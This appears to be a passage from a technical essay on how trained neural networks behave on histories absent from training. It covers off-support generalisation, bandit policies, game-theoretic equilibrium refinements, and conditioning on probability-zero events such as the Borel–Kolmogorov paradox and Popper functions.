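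The match with LIN is closer than optimality on average can guarantee. If no history is more than $C$ times as likely in the test as in training, the decomposition of the excess loss implies that the network's expected divergence from the exact algorithm in the test is at most $C$ times its excess loss in training. (Li and Teng prove a bound with the same factor for squared prediction error.) For a LIN-trained network tested on uniform segment lengths, $C$ can be set at roughly 13,000, so an excess of 0.001 bits per training sequence could in principle grow to about 13 bits. There are also about $10^{77}$ strings of 256 tosses, and no training run can include more than a tiny fraction of them, so the networks must have generalised well from the strings they were trained on.

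### Beyond the trained length

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the usual statistical guarantees do not apply to sequences longer than the training episodes, because these are off-support. For example, suppose a policy is trained on sequences of 100 coin tosses, where each sequence uses a coin with a uniformly random bias. The policy could use Laplace's rule for the first 100 forecasts and forecast 1/2 for every later toss without any excess training loss.

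At each step, a recurrent network combines its memory state with the new input to produce the next state. Ortega and colleagues write that when a combination never came up in training, the accuracy of the result depends on "the generalization ability of the function approximator", meaning the network. They say this applies especially to sequences longer than the training episodes.

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on PTW sequences of 256 tosses and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. All of them fell further behind the exact PTW algorithm as the sequences grew. The LSTMs, with or without a stack, did best, and the plain recurrent network with a stack did worst. None of the recurrent networks failed completely.

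A single sequence of 512 tosses without a switch shows the differences. The transformer predicts poorly from toss 256 onward. The LSTM stays fairly close to the exact forecasts, with its main losses around tosses 128 and 384. Toss 128 was the most likely switching point in training, which would explain the loss there. Toss 384 comes 128 tosses after the end of the training range, so the LSTM seems to have repeated the training pattern in the second half.

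Leaving the support explains only part of the decline. The PTW prior also changes with sequence length, so the most likely switching point moves from 128 at 256 tosses to 256 at 512 tosses. Networks trained on 32 tosses did worse than specially trained networks on both longer and shorter sequences, even though every history in the shorter sequences has positive probability in training. Training determines the optimal forecasts for these shorter sequences, but those forecasts assume the wrong switching points. The comparison on long sequences probably mixes this error with the effects of unfamiliar histories. The exact PTW algorithm for 4,096 tosses is only one possible benchmark, because data of length 256 do not determine how the process continues.

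In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) ran a cleaner test of sequence length. Their sequences come from hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols, and each prompt begins with a description of the model that generates it. The rules therefore stay the same however long the sequence runs. The researchers trained a transformer on 20-step sequences and compared the uncertainty (entropy) of its outputs with the exact value. They also trained a variant whose top two layers lack attention, the operation that combines information from different positions.

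| Sequence length | Average entropy error, full transformer (bits) | Average entropy error, variant (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (trained length) | 0.000075 | 0.00157 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

At the trained length both errors are tiny. At 50 steps the variant's error is 1.79 bits, which is large given that the entropy of five outcomes is at most 2.32 bits, while the full transformer stays close to the exact value. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the full transformer learned an update rule that works at any position. Its small errors support this, although its error at 50 steps is nearly 400 times its error at 20. Entropy is an incomplete check because two different forecasts can have the same entropy, and the paper's more complete comparison for this task covers only the trained length.

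In that experiment, five random initialisations produced nearly the same error curves, so the architecture mattered much more than the starting weights. In other cases the starting weights matter a great deal. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes transformers trained simultaneously on addition at lengths 1 to 16 and on related tasks at lengths up to 32. Across five runs that differed only in their initial weights, addition accuracy was stable up to length 16 but varied widely between 17 and 32.

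### Inputs that no coin can produce

A history can also fall outside the support without being too long. In experiments with coins of random bias, Genewein and colleagues (2025) placed six extra inputs before each sequence to prepare a trained network for a coin with bias 0.2. Using real tosses as these inputs gives limited help because, under Laplace's rule, one head in six tosses gives a forecast of 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125, and the forecast keeps changing as new tosses arrive. None of the 64 possible prefixes of real tosses made the networks optimal for the 0.2 coin.

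The researchers then replaced the six tosses with vectors that represent neither heads nor tails, and tuned the vectors to lower the loss. With this "soft prompt", both an LSTM and a transformer predicted the 0.2 coin optimally. Performance declined only slightly on sequences of 200 tosses, although the tuning had used sequences of 50 and the original training sequences of 100. An exact Bayesian predictor can't serve as the reference for such a prompt, because its formula is defined only for heads and tails.

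The trained weights still limited what the soft prompts could do. No prompt made the networks optimal when the test coin was equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and networks could learn this task only when the researchers changed their weights. Training also seems to have made the networks more stable. A soft prompt could make even an untrained transformer predict this coin quite well for the 50 tosses used in tuning, but its predictions then quickly got worse.

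## A bandit player: the situations its own choices avoid

A coin predictor doesn't affect the coin, so the tasks alone determine which histories occur. A policy that acts also affects its histories. If it never takes a certain action, the histories that follow that action never occur, even when every task is a training task.

The standard small example is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly pulls one of several slot-machine arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. Suppose there are two arms and ten pulls. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.9 in every task. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.1 in half of the tasks and 0.2 in the other half. Pulling A every time earns 9 on average, and no policy can earn more on average, because B is worse in every task.

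### Two factors in the probability of a history

For an acting policy, a history lists actions as well as observations: $h = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$. Ortega and colleagues write its probability as an average over tasks in which the policy's action probabilities also appear. Since the policy never receives the task label, these action probabilities are the same for every task and can come out of the average:

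$$P^\pi(h) = C_\pi(h)\, W(h), \qquad C_\pi(h) = \prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}), \qquad W(h) = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau) \prod_k P(o_k \mid \tau, h_{<k}, a_k).$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. The factor $C_\pi(h)$ is the probability that the policy makes these choices when the observations are the ones in $h$. The factor $W(h)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn task produces these observations if someone takes these actions. The expected return is then

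$$J(\pi) = \sum_h C_\pi(h)\, W(h) \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, r(h, a),$$

where $r(h,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for action $a$ after $h$, and the sum covers every history after which the policy has to act.

In the coin examples, the weight $M(h)$ was the same for every predictor, so the best forecast after one history did not depend on the forecasts after others. In the bandit, the weights change with the policy. A policy that responds badly to some history can either improve its response or make earlier choices that prevent the history from occurring. Avoiding the history is enough to earn the maximum of 9.

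When the ten-sided die came up seven, $W(h)$ was zero and the posterior was undefined. After a pull of arm B, the zero factor is instead the player's probability of choosing B, so the posterior still follows from Bayes' rule. The pull itself is not evidence about the task because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, the player chose it without knowing the task. If B gives a reward, the probability of the 0.2 task rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected reward from another pull of B is 1/6. If B gives no reward, the expected reward from another pull is about 0.147. Arm A's expected reward is 0.9 in either case, so the best response to an accidental pull of B is to go back to A. A policy that never pulls B can earn the maximum return without having learned this response.

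### The cost of one slip

Two policies might both always pull A as long as nothing goes wrong. If an accident, such as a faulty button or a software error, causes a pull of B, the first policy returns to A and the second stays with B for the rest of the episode.

If the first pull goes to B by mistake, that pull earns 0.15 on average. The first policy then averages 0.9 on each of the nine remaining pulls, and the second averages 0.15.

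| Policy | No slips | First pull slips to B | First pull slips in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to A | 9 | 8.25 | 8.9925 |
| Stays with B | 9 | 1.5 | 8.925 |

Without slips, training does not favor either policy. With slips in 1% of episodes, the policies' average returns differ by 0.0675, less than 1% of the total. Returns vary by about 1 from episode to episode through luck, so a developer would need roughly 2,000 test episodes of each policy before the gap reached two standard errors. If every pull has a 1% chance of slipping to B, the gap grows to about 0.33. If only the first pull can slip, and does so in 0.1% of episodes, the gap shrinks to 0.00675. A developer who stops training within 0.01 of the best possible return could then end up with either policy.

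### Optimal from the start, or optimal after any past

Both policies are Bayes-optimal, because Bayes-optimality concerns only the expected return from the start of the episode. Ortega and colleagues use a stricter definition for acting policies, which requires an optimal policy to maximise the expected sum of future rewards after any past. The policy that stays with B doesn't meet this definition, because after a pull of B it could earn more by switching.

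Dynamic programming finds a policy of the stricter kind by working backwards. On the last pull, A is better whatever has happened before. On the second-to-last pull, A is again better, because the player will choose A next whatever they choose now. The same argument applies to each earlier pull, back to the first. The calculation covers every history, including those the finished policy avoids.

A training loop samples episodes from the current policy, so each history influences the weights in proportion to how often it occurs. As the policy pulls B less often, training less often corrects what it does after those pulls. Training therefore enforces the first definition, but it enforces the second only for histories that still appear in the episodes. Any good behaviour after other histories has to come from earlier training or from generalisation.

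### How exploration widens coverage

Reinforcement learning usually includes deliberate randomness, because a learner has to try actions to find out what they are worth. In the method that Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates a value $q(a)$ for each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, and the policy chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\beta q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta q(a')}}.$$

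Training starts at $\beta = 0$, where all actions are equally likely, and gradually raises $\beta$ until the policy nearly always picks the action with the highest value. Ortega and colleagues write that this gradual reduction in randomness, called annealing, gives the network time to learn the values of inferior branches before it commits to a policy.

In the bandit example, pulling B once instead of A lowers the return by 0.75. Once the network has learned the values, the probability of pulling B is 1/2 at $\beta = 0$, about 2.3% at $\beta = 5$ and about 1 in 1,800 at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 20$, a million ten-pull episodes would contain about three pulls of B. The early random phase covers every history and is enough to teach the network to return to A after a pull of B. Later, the weights keep changing to suit the histories that are still common, and if the response to B gets worse,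 almost no episodes remain to correct it.

This kind of randomness also makes an action rarer the more reward it loses, so a policy gets the least practice at recovering from its worst mistakes. A fixed slip rate makes small and large mistakes equally often, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 but sits next to another that gives −20, and 1% of presses land on the wrong one. Aiming for the first button then earns 0.79 on average, so training with slips favours a safe button that gives 0.9. If the slips stop after training, the policy loses 0.1 per press by still choosing the safe one.

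Ortega and colleagues also describe a training method that uses an expert who knows the best action in each task. The learner chooses the actions during training, and the expert's choices serve only to score them. In the bandit, recordings of the expert would contain only pulls of A. When the learner plays, its early mistakes produce histories that include pulls of B, and the expert's choice gives the correct response to each.

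### Why Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards

The four acting tasks in the experiments by Mikulik and colleagues were bandits with two arms and 20 pulls. Two gave rewards of 0 or 1, and the other two gave rewards drawn from a normal distribution. The networks learned to maximise discounted return, in which each reward counts 5% less than the one before. The reference agent calculated a Gittins index for each arm, which combines the arm's expected reward with the value of learning more about it, and pulled the arm with the higher index.

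Mikulik and colleagues could not compare outputs directly, as they had for the prediction tasks, because, in their words, "there are multiple optimal policies". Instead they compared the average reward over 500 episodes:

$$d = \left| \frac{1}{500} \sum_{k=1}^{500} \sum_{t=1}^{20} \big( r_t^{\text{exact}} - r_t^{\text{network}} \big) \right|.$$

They do not explain where the multiple optimal policies come from, but there are two sources, ties and unreached histories. If the player has the same initial information about both arms, either is an equally good first pull. Such a tie can leave many histories unreached, since a policy that always starts with the left arm never meets a history that starts with the right one. When arms pay 0 or 1, each pull has four possible combinations of choice and result, so there are $4^{19}$ possible histories before the last pull. A policy that makes no random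 choices can reach only $2^{19}$ of them, or one in 524,288, whereas a coin predictor can meet every string of heads and tails.

By this measure, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the reference agent, which is good evidence that they play nearly optimally from the start of an episode. But the measure does not detect differences that do not affect reward, so it would give a distance of zero between the policy that returns to A and the one that stays with B.

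To compare memory states in the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues had to give both agents the same inputs. They let the trained network play and fed its actions and rewards to the reference agent, so this comparison too covered only histories that the network's own choices produced. A researcher could test other histories by forcing the network to pull the wrong arm and checking whether its next choices are still optimal.

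The networks' choices were somewhat random during training because the objective rewarded entropy in those choices, with a weight of 0.003. At that weight, the best policy would still sometimes pull an arm that is nearly as good as the best one. But with the 0.75 gap between A and B, it would pull B with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### The same problem in game theory

Game theorists studied choices in situations that never arise long before anyone trained networks on bandits. In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player would do in every situation, including those that are never reached. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This condition does not constrain moves in unreached situations.

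The average of two optimal policies can be worse than either. In a one-player game from Hillas and Kohlberg's *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, the player either takes 1 immediately or continues to a second choice between 1 and 0. Two strategies earn the maximum. One takes 1 immediately but plans to choose 0 at the second choice, and the other continues and then chooses 1. A player who mixes these strategies half and half at each choice earns only 0.75 on average, because the mixture sometimes continues and then chooses 0. Averaging can't make optimal predictors worse under log loss, since they all make the same forecasts wherever the weight is positive.

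In a two-player game, a move that is never made can still affect what the other player does. In another game from Hillas and Kohlberg, Player 1 can end the game, with payoffs of 2 for Player 1 and 5 for Player 2. Otherwise Player 2 chooses between payoffs of 4 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2, or 0 for both. If Player 2 plans to choose the zeros, Player 1 does best to end the game. Player 2 then loses nothing by the plan, because it is never carried out, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) give ruling out equilibria based on such non-credible threats as a reason to consider behaviour off the equilibrium path.

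#### Subgame perfection

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed the first remedy, subgame perfection, in 1965. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that starts from a position known to the player who moves there and can be treated as a game of its own. If Player 2 gets to move, a payoff of 1 is better than 0, so Player 2 would not carry out the threat, and Player 1 lets the game continue.

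Hillas and Kohlberg relate this to dynamic programming, where a single player's optimal strategy must remain optimal from any point onward. Their one-player game shows that maximising the payoff from the start does not guarantee this, so it has to be required separately.

Subgame perfection assumes that players will act rationally even after a move that no rational player would make. In one of Hillas and Kohlberg's examples, Player 1 can take 3 immediately or pass the move to Player 2, after which Player 1 can get at most 2. Player 2 can then end the game with 1 for each player or return the move to Player 1, who chooses between 2 each and 0 each. Under subgame perfection, Player 2 relies on Player 1 to choose 2, although Player 1 has just turned down 3. Hillas and Kohlberg respond that the issue doesn't affect how rational players play, since they never reach this situation. This answer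 doesn't help much with a trained policy that can slip, because the question is what the policy does after the slip.

The remedy also depends on what the players can observe. In the bandit, chance selects a task before the first pull and hides it from the player. If the game tree starts with this selection, the player never fully knows its later position in the tree, so the only subgame is the whole game. Subgame perfection then permits the policy that stays with B.

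#### The trembling hand

Selten (1975) acknowledged in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that his first definition did not solve every problem with unreached parts of a game. His new definition, trembling-hand perfection, assumes that players always have some chance of making a mistake. A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if each player's intended choices are optimal against every version in some sequence of slightly random versions of the set. Every action is possible in each version, and the randomness shrinks to zero along the sequence.

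This rules out staying with B, because a player who sometimes pulls B by mistake earns more by returning to A. The 1% slips above are trembles of this kind. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if the players remember everything they knew and did earlier (perfect recall). A policy that uses its full history meets this condition, but a network with limited memory may not.

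The definition also assumes that mistakes at different decisions are independent, which would not hold if a jammed button caused ten slips in a row. It also has players guard against their own future mistakes. In an example by Jean-François Mertens that Hillas and Kohlberg discuss, two players vote on which of them should make a simple decision. Both can see the right answer, yet in every trembling-hand equilibrium at least one player votes for the other out of concern about making a mistake. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) studies this problem alongside an alternative concept in which players allow only for the mistakes of others. A developer who trains with slips faces a similar choice about whether the policy should allow for its own mistakes, as the policy that avoided the better button did.

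#### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. When a player cannot tell which position the game has reached, the best move may depend on how likely each position is. Milchtaich explains that Bayes' rule cannot supply these probabilities if the equilibrium strategies never lead to any of those positions. A sequential equilibrium therefore includes the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. The beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every action has positive probability, as the probabilities of actions the equilibrium rules out shrink to zero. Different ways of shrinking these probabilities can lead to different beliefs.

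For the bandit player, the task distribution and Bayes' rule still determine the probability of each task after a pull of B, so this difficulty does not arise. Requiring the player to act optimally from there rules out staying with B. For this player, sequential equilibrium therefore matches Ortega and colleagues' stricter definition on every history the tasks can produce.

In games with several players, the beliefs are harder to justify. Kreps and Wilson claimed that a player could always explain an unexpected position by supposing that the opponents had been using some other single strategy from the start. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, give a counterexample and add that even where such an explanation exists, it can conflict with the assumption that the opponents will now follow their original strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg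 consider the rule for beliefs more natural than this criticism suggests, and cite later work that derives it from other principles. They report that for almost all payoffs, sequential and trembling-hand equilibrium select the same strategies.

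## A point on a sphere: why conditioning on probability zero has no single answer

Bayes' rule still worked after the bandit player accidentally pulled arm B, because the player's own choices made that history improbable, not the tasks. The rule fails when no task can produce the history, because the posterior is then 0/0. This happened when the ten-sided die came up seven, and it happens when the predictor trained on an always-heads coin and an always-tails coin is given heads and then tails.

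If probability theory had a correct way to condition on a history with probability zero, a policy that departed from it would be making a mistake, even if the mistake did not affect its training performance. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed several ways, but each needs an assumption that the training distribution does not contain, and different assumptions lead to different forecasts.

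### Forecasts without weights

Ortega and colleagues require each task to specify a forecast after every history, which still leaves the posterior weights undefined. Suppose that the always-heads coin forecasts heads with probability 1 even after a tail, and the always-tails coin forecasts heads with probability 0 even after a head. If $w$ is the posterior weight of the always-heads coin, the forecast of heads after heads-tails is

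$$w \times 1 + (1 - w) \times 0 = w.$$

Since $w$ is undefined, the forecast can be anything from 0 to 1.

The range is narrower in the example with the fair die and the loaded die. If the forecast for each die stays the same after a seven, any weighted average of the two puts the chance of a six between 1/6 and 1/2. But this range holds only if the policy's forecast must be a weighted average, which the training loss does not require. A policy that forecasts a six with probability 0.9 after a seven has the same loss.

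A designer may also have to choose the weights more than once. If the designer sets $w$ to 1/2 after heads-tails and the third toss is a head, Bayes' rule eliminates the always-tails coin and raises $w$ to 1. If the fourth toss is then a tail, the rule gives 0/0 again, and the designer has to choose new weights.

### One circle, two answers

For some events of probability zero, the conditional probability seems obvious. Hájek (2003) considers a point chosen uniformly from the Earth's surface, treated as a perfect sphere, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Yet the equator has no area, so the usual formula, $P(A \mid B) = P(A \cap B)/P(B)$, gives 0/0 here as well.

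Conditioning on a great circle through the poles is more problematic. Let $C$ be the circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the 180° meridian. Given that the random point lies on $C$, what is the probability that it lies within 45° of the equator?

Half of the circle's length is within 45° of the equator, which suggests a probability of 1/2. But about 70.7% of the Earth's surface is within 45° of the equator, and every point on that surface lies on some great circle through the poles. These circles differ only by a rotation about the Earth's axis, so they should all have the same probability. If that probability were 1/2, the average over all the circles would also be 1/2, not 70.7%.

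This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. It is easier to understand if we replace the circle $C$ with a thin region of positive area, apply the usual formula, and then let the region shrink towards $C$.

One such region is a wedge, like a segment of an orange, containing every point whose longitude is within a small angle of $C$. It is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, with a width proportional to $\cos\varphi$ at latitude $\varphi$. The share of its area within 45° of the equator is

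$$\frac{\int_{-\pi/4}^{\pi/4} \cos\varphi \, d\varphi}{\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\varphi \, d\varphi} = \frac{\sqrt2}{2} \approx 0.707,$$

however thin the wedge is. Another such region is a band containing every point within a small distance of $C$. It has the same width all the way round, so as it gets thinner, the share within 45° of the equator approaches 1/2.

Strips of other shapes give other answers, because the limiting probability of each stretch of the circle depends on the strip's relative width there. Hájek points out that strips around the equator that are wider in the west than in the east would give the western hemisphere a probability above 1/2.

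The same thing can happen with two points. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, considers a number $X$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, given that it is either 1/4 or 3/4. By symmetry, the two values seem equally likely. But the same draw can also be described by its square root, which has density $2y$ at the value $y$ and is now given to be either 1/2 or about 0.866. The density at 0.866 is 1.73 times the density at 1/2, which suggests that the probability of $X = 1/4$ is about 0.37.

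Myrvold concludes that the set-up does not determine an answer in such cases, and that people who find one obvious are relying on an unstated symmetry. On the sphere, they could require that any rotation mapping a circle onto itself leave the conditional probabilities on that circle unchanged, which gives 1/2 for $C$. But this requirement can't hold for every condition. Suppose the condition is that the point lies on the equator at a longitude that is a rational number of degrees. Rotational symmetry gives every such point the same probability, which must be zero because there are infinitely many of them. Since the points are countable, the standard axioms then imply that their total probability is also zero, but it should be one.

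### Conditioning on a partition

Kolmogorov's solution was to stop treating the circle as an isolated event. In his theory, a conditional probability always belongs to a partition, which divides all the possibilities into cells so that exactly one cell occurs. A *regular conditional probability* assigns a probability distribution $P(\cdot \mid c)$ to each cell $c$. These distributions must average out correctly, so for every event $B$ and every collection $S$ of cells to which the theory assigns a probability,

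$$\int_S P(B \mid c)\, dP(c) = P(B \cap S).$$

The great circles through the poles form one partition, if we ignore the poles themselves. For this partition, a probability of 0.707 on every circle satisfies the equation, but 1/2 does not. The circles parallel to $C$, including $C$ itself, form another partition. For this one, the natural answer for $C$ is 1/2. The probability rises with distance from $C$ and reaches 1 at 45°, which is why the average over the whole sphere is still 0.707.

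In *Conditioning using conditional expectations*, Gyenis, Rédei and Hofer-Szabó (2015) call the puzzle a "pseudo-paradox" because the two calculations use different conditioning set-ups, so they do not give conflicting answers to one question.

Some statisticians object that a person who learns only that an event has occurred needs one answer, whatever partition the event came from. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, replies that the way a person learns something always implies a partition, even in simple cases. Suppose two of three prisoners will be executed, and the third prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard names the first. The guard's two possible answers form a partition, and conditioning on the answer leaves the third prisoner's chance of survival at 1/3, provided the guard chooses at random when both of the others will die. Conditioning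 on "the first will die" would instead give 1/2, but "the first will die" and "the second will die" are not cells of a partition, since both can be true.

For a trained predictor, the input format determines the partition. Suppose a trainer draws random points on the sphere and asks two predictors whether each point is within 45° of the equator. One predictor receives the great circle that passes through the point and the poles. The other receives the point's signed distance from $C$. For an input that means "the point is on $C$", the natural forecast is 0.707 for the first predictor and 0.5 for the second. Each would do worse with the other's forecast. For example, if the first predictor answered 0.5 for every circle, its average log loss would rise by about 0.088 nats per point.

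Even with the partition fixed, the equation does not determine the forecast for one particular circle. It constrains only integrals, and changing $P(\cdot \mid c)$ on a set of cells with total probability zero does not change any integral. Easwaran explains that a regular conditional probability is therefore unique only up to such null sets. The first predictor could answer 0.1 for $C$ and 0.707 for all other circles without changing its expected loss, because the expected loss is also an average over the training distribution.

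When histories are discrete, each history is a cell, and an impossible history is a cell with probability zero. Kolmogorov's theory allows any forecast after an impossible history, so it does not determine the forecasts that the loss leaves unconstrained.

### Rare coins decide the forecast

The wedges and bands on the sphere have a counterpart in training. A developer can give a zero-probability history positive probability by adding a few other tasks, then reduce the weight of those tasks towards zero.

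Suppose the trainer uses the always-heads and always-tails coins in most episodes and a fair coin in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Only the fair coin can produce heads-tails, so the posterior gives it all the weight after that history:

$$M_\varepsilon(\text{heads} \mid \text{heads, tails}) = \frac{\varepsilon \times \tfrac18}{\varepsilon \times \tfrac14} = \tfrac12.$$

Now suppose the rare coin alternates strictly and is equally likely to start with either face. Then

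$$M_\varepsilon(\text{heads} \mid \text{heads, tails}) = \frac{\varepsilon \times \tfrac12}{\varepsilon \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

In both cases $\varepsilon$ cancels, so the forecast is the same whether the rare coin appears in one episode in ten or one in a trillion. By contrast, the forecasts that the original two coins already determined approach their original values as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. After a single head, for example, the forecast of another head is $1 - \varepsilon/2$ with the fair coin and $1 - \varepsilon$ with the alternating coin, and both approach 1.

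If the trainer adds both rare coins with equal weight, the forecast after heads-tails is 5/6. In general, the forecast depends on the ratio of the two weights and can take any value between 1/2 and 1. If the ratio keeps changing as the weights shrink, the forecast may not converge.

Small changes of this kind can produce all four of the policies that tied on these coins earlier. The forecasts in the table below are the limits as each change shrinks to zero.

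| Small change to the two-coin training distribution | Forecast of heads after heads, tails | After heads, tails, tails | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fair coin in a few episodes | 1/2 | 1/2 | Forecast 1/2 once both faces have appeared |
| Let each later toss occasionally differ from the first toss | 1 | 1 | Repeat the first toss |
| Let each toss occasionally differ from the one before | 0 | 0 | Repeat the latest toss |
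| Draw each coin's bias from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Forecast the share of heads so far |

In the last row, the biases follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to a small number $a$. The optimal forecast is (heads + $a$)/(tosses + 2$a$). With $a = 1$ this is Laplace's rule, and as $a$ approaches zero it approaches the share of heads so far.

Real training data contain errors and oddities, so a developer may have made one of these changes without knowing it. Even then, training might not find the forecast that the change implies. If one episode in a million uses a fair coin, a run of a billion episodes contains about 250 fair-coin episodes that start with heads-tails. A run of a million episodes has a 78% chance of containing none, in which case the training loss still doesn't constrain the forecast.

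### Any off-support behaviour can be a limit

Optimal forecasts are unique when the distribution has full support, meaning that every history has positive probability. For a predictor, any forecast after an impossible history is the limit of optimal forecasts for full-support distributions, so requiring forecasts to be such limits does not rule any out.

To prove this, let observations come from an alphabet of $k$ symbols and let episodes have a fixed length. Choose any rule $g$ that gives a forecast after every off-support history, and assume for now that $g$ never gives any symbol probability zero. Then construct one extra task, $Q$:

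1. While the history is one that the training tasks could have produced, $Q$ draws the next symbol uniformly from the alphabet.
2. Once the history is off-support, $Q$ draws the next symbol from the forecast that $g$ gives.

$Q$ can produce every history, because it never gives a symbol probability zero. Now mix a small amount of $Q$ into the training distribution:

$$M_\varepsilon = (1 - \varepsilon)\, M + \varepsilon\, Q.$$

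This mixture has full support. After an off-support history $h$, the original distribution contributes nothing, and the optimal forecast is

$$M_\varepsilon(x \mid h) = \frac{\varepsilon\, Q(hx)}{\varepsilon\, Q(h)} = g(x \mid h)$$

for every positive $\varepsilon$. After a history with $M(h) > 0$, the contribution of $Q$ disappears as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the forecast approaches $M(x \mid h)$. If $g$ does give some symbols probability zero, replace it with $(1 - \varepsilon)\,g$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the uniform forecast. This version is always positive and approaches $g$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. So whatever a predictor does off-support, it is the limit of uniquely optimal behaviour for a sequence of full-support distributions that approach the training distribution.

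Trembling-hand perfection ruled out the bandit policy that stayed with arm B because it perturbed only the player's actions, and the tasks still determined what each action would earn. Here we have to perturb the tasks, and the forecast depends on which perturbation we choose.

Assumptions about which tasks are rare can narrow the possible forecasts. Suppose a developer adds only coins with a fixed bias, tossed independently. The order of the tosses then carries no information, so the forecast must be the same after heads-tails as after tails-heads. This rules out forecasting that the next toss will repeat the first one, or that it will repeat the latest one. But the forecast after heads-tails can still be any number between 0 and 1, since adding only a rare coin that lands heads with probability $p$ makes the forecast $p$.

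### What continuity settles

The predictor that outputs 0.1 for $C$ and 0.707 for every other circle looks artificial. Most neural networks are continuous in their inputs, so a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output. A continuous network that outputs 0.707 for every other circle must therefore also output 0.707 for $C$.

More generally, if two continuous policies agree with probability one under the training distribution, they agree everywhere on its closed support. If they differed at some point of the support, continuity would make them differ throughout a neighbourhood of that point. By definition, every neighbourhood of a point in the support has positive probability, so the policies would differ with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption.

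If a predictor receives the great circle through the poles that contains the point, continuity fixes its forecast for $C$ at 0.707. If it instead receives the point's distance from $C$, continuity fixes its forecast at distance zero at 0.5. Continuity therefore determines a single version of the conditional probability only after the partition is chosen.

A continuous version also does not always exist. Suppose the input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 if the number is below 1/2 and 0.7 if it is above. The optimal forecast jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at 1/2, so no continuous network can match it on both sides. Easwaran suggests continuity as a way to choose among versions but sees no good reason to think that a continuous density always exists.

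The result also requires exact optimality. A continuous network's output can still dip to 0.1 in a narrow region around $C$. If that region has a probability of one in a million, the dip adds at most about a millionth of a nat to the expected loss.

Continuity leaves a policy largely unconstrained outside the support. Suppose the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1. One policy returns $x$ for every input $x$, while another returns $x$ up to 1 and $2x - 1$ after that. Both are continuous and agree on the interval, but for the input 3 they return 3 and 5. Even infinitely differentiable policies can agree on the interval and differ outside it. In practice, the 100 small networks that Müller and colleagues trained on the inputs 0 and 1 gave different answers in between. Under the much stronger condition of analyticity, two policies that agree on the interval must agree everywhere, which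 matters for the arithmetic transformers discussed below.

Continuity does not constrain forecasts after strings of coin tosses. No sequence of other strings gets closer and closer to the string heads-tails, so any forecast after it is compatible with continuity. A network is continuous in the vectors that represent heads and tails, but training uses only those two vectors and none between them.

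### Making conditional probability basic

The approaches so far all try to derive conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. Hájek argues that this is backwards, because some conditional probabilities have definite values even when the condition has probability zero. For example, the probability of any possible event given itself is 1, and a fair coin still lands heads with probability 1/2 given that some unrelated quantity took one exact value out of a continuum. He concludes that we should treat conditional probability as primitive and define unconditional probability in terms of it. The usual formula then constrains conditional probabilities wherever $P(B)$ is positive.

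The philosopher Karl Popper had already worked out a theory of this kind in the 1950s. A Popper function assigns a number $p(A \mid B)$ directly to pairs of statements, and its central rule is

$$p(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = p(A \mid B \text{ and } C)\; p(B \mid C).$$

If $p(B \mid C)$ is zero, both sides of the rule are zero whatever $p(A \mid B \text{ and } C)$ is. So $p(A \mid B \text{ and } C)$ can have a definite value, but the rule does not determine it.

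Easwaran describes a theorem by John Kemeny that, in the finite case, every Popper function is equivalent to an ordered list of ordinary probability distributions, or layers. Each outcome has positive probability in at most one layer. To condition on an event, we apply the usual formula in the first layer that gives the event positive probability. The first layer contains the ordinary unconditional probabilities. The Popper function adds the later layers, and the first layer doesn't constrain how they divide up the remaining outcomes.

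For the two training coins and ten tosses, the first layer gives probability 1/2 each to ten heads and ten tails. If the second layer spreads its probability evenly over all the other strings, the forecast of heads after heads-tails is 1/2. If the second layer gives probability only to the two alternating strings, that forecast is 1, and a third layer is needed for a forecast after heads-tails-tails. An event is "abnormal" if no layer gives it positive probability. Conditional on such an event, a Popper function gives every statement probability 1, including both heads and tails. Training supplies only the first layer, which determines the forecasts after 19 of the 1,023 histories shorter than ten tosses. The later layers have to determine the other 1,004.

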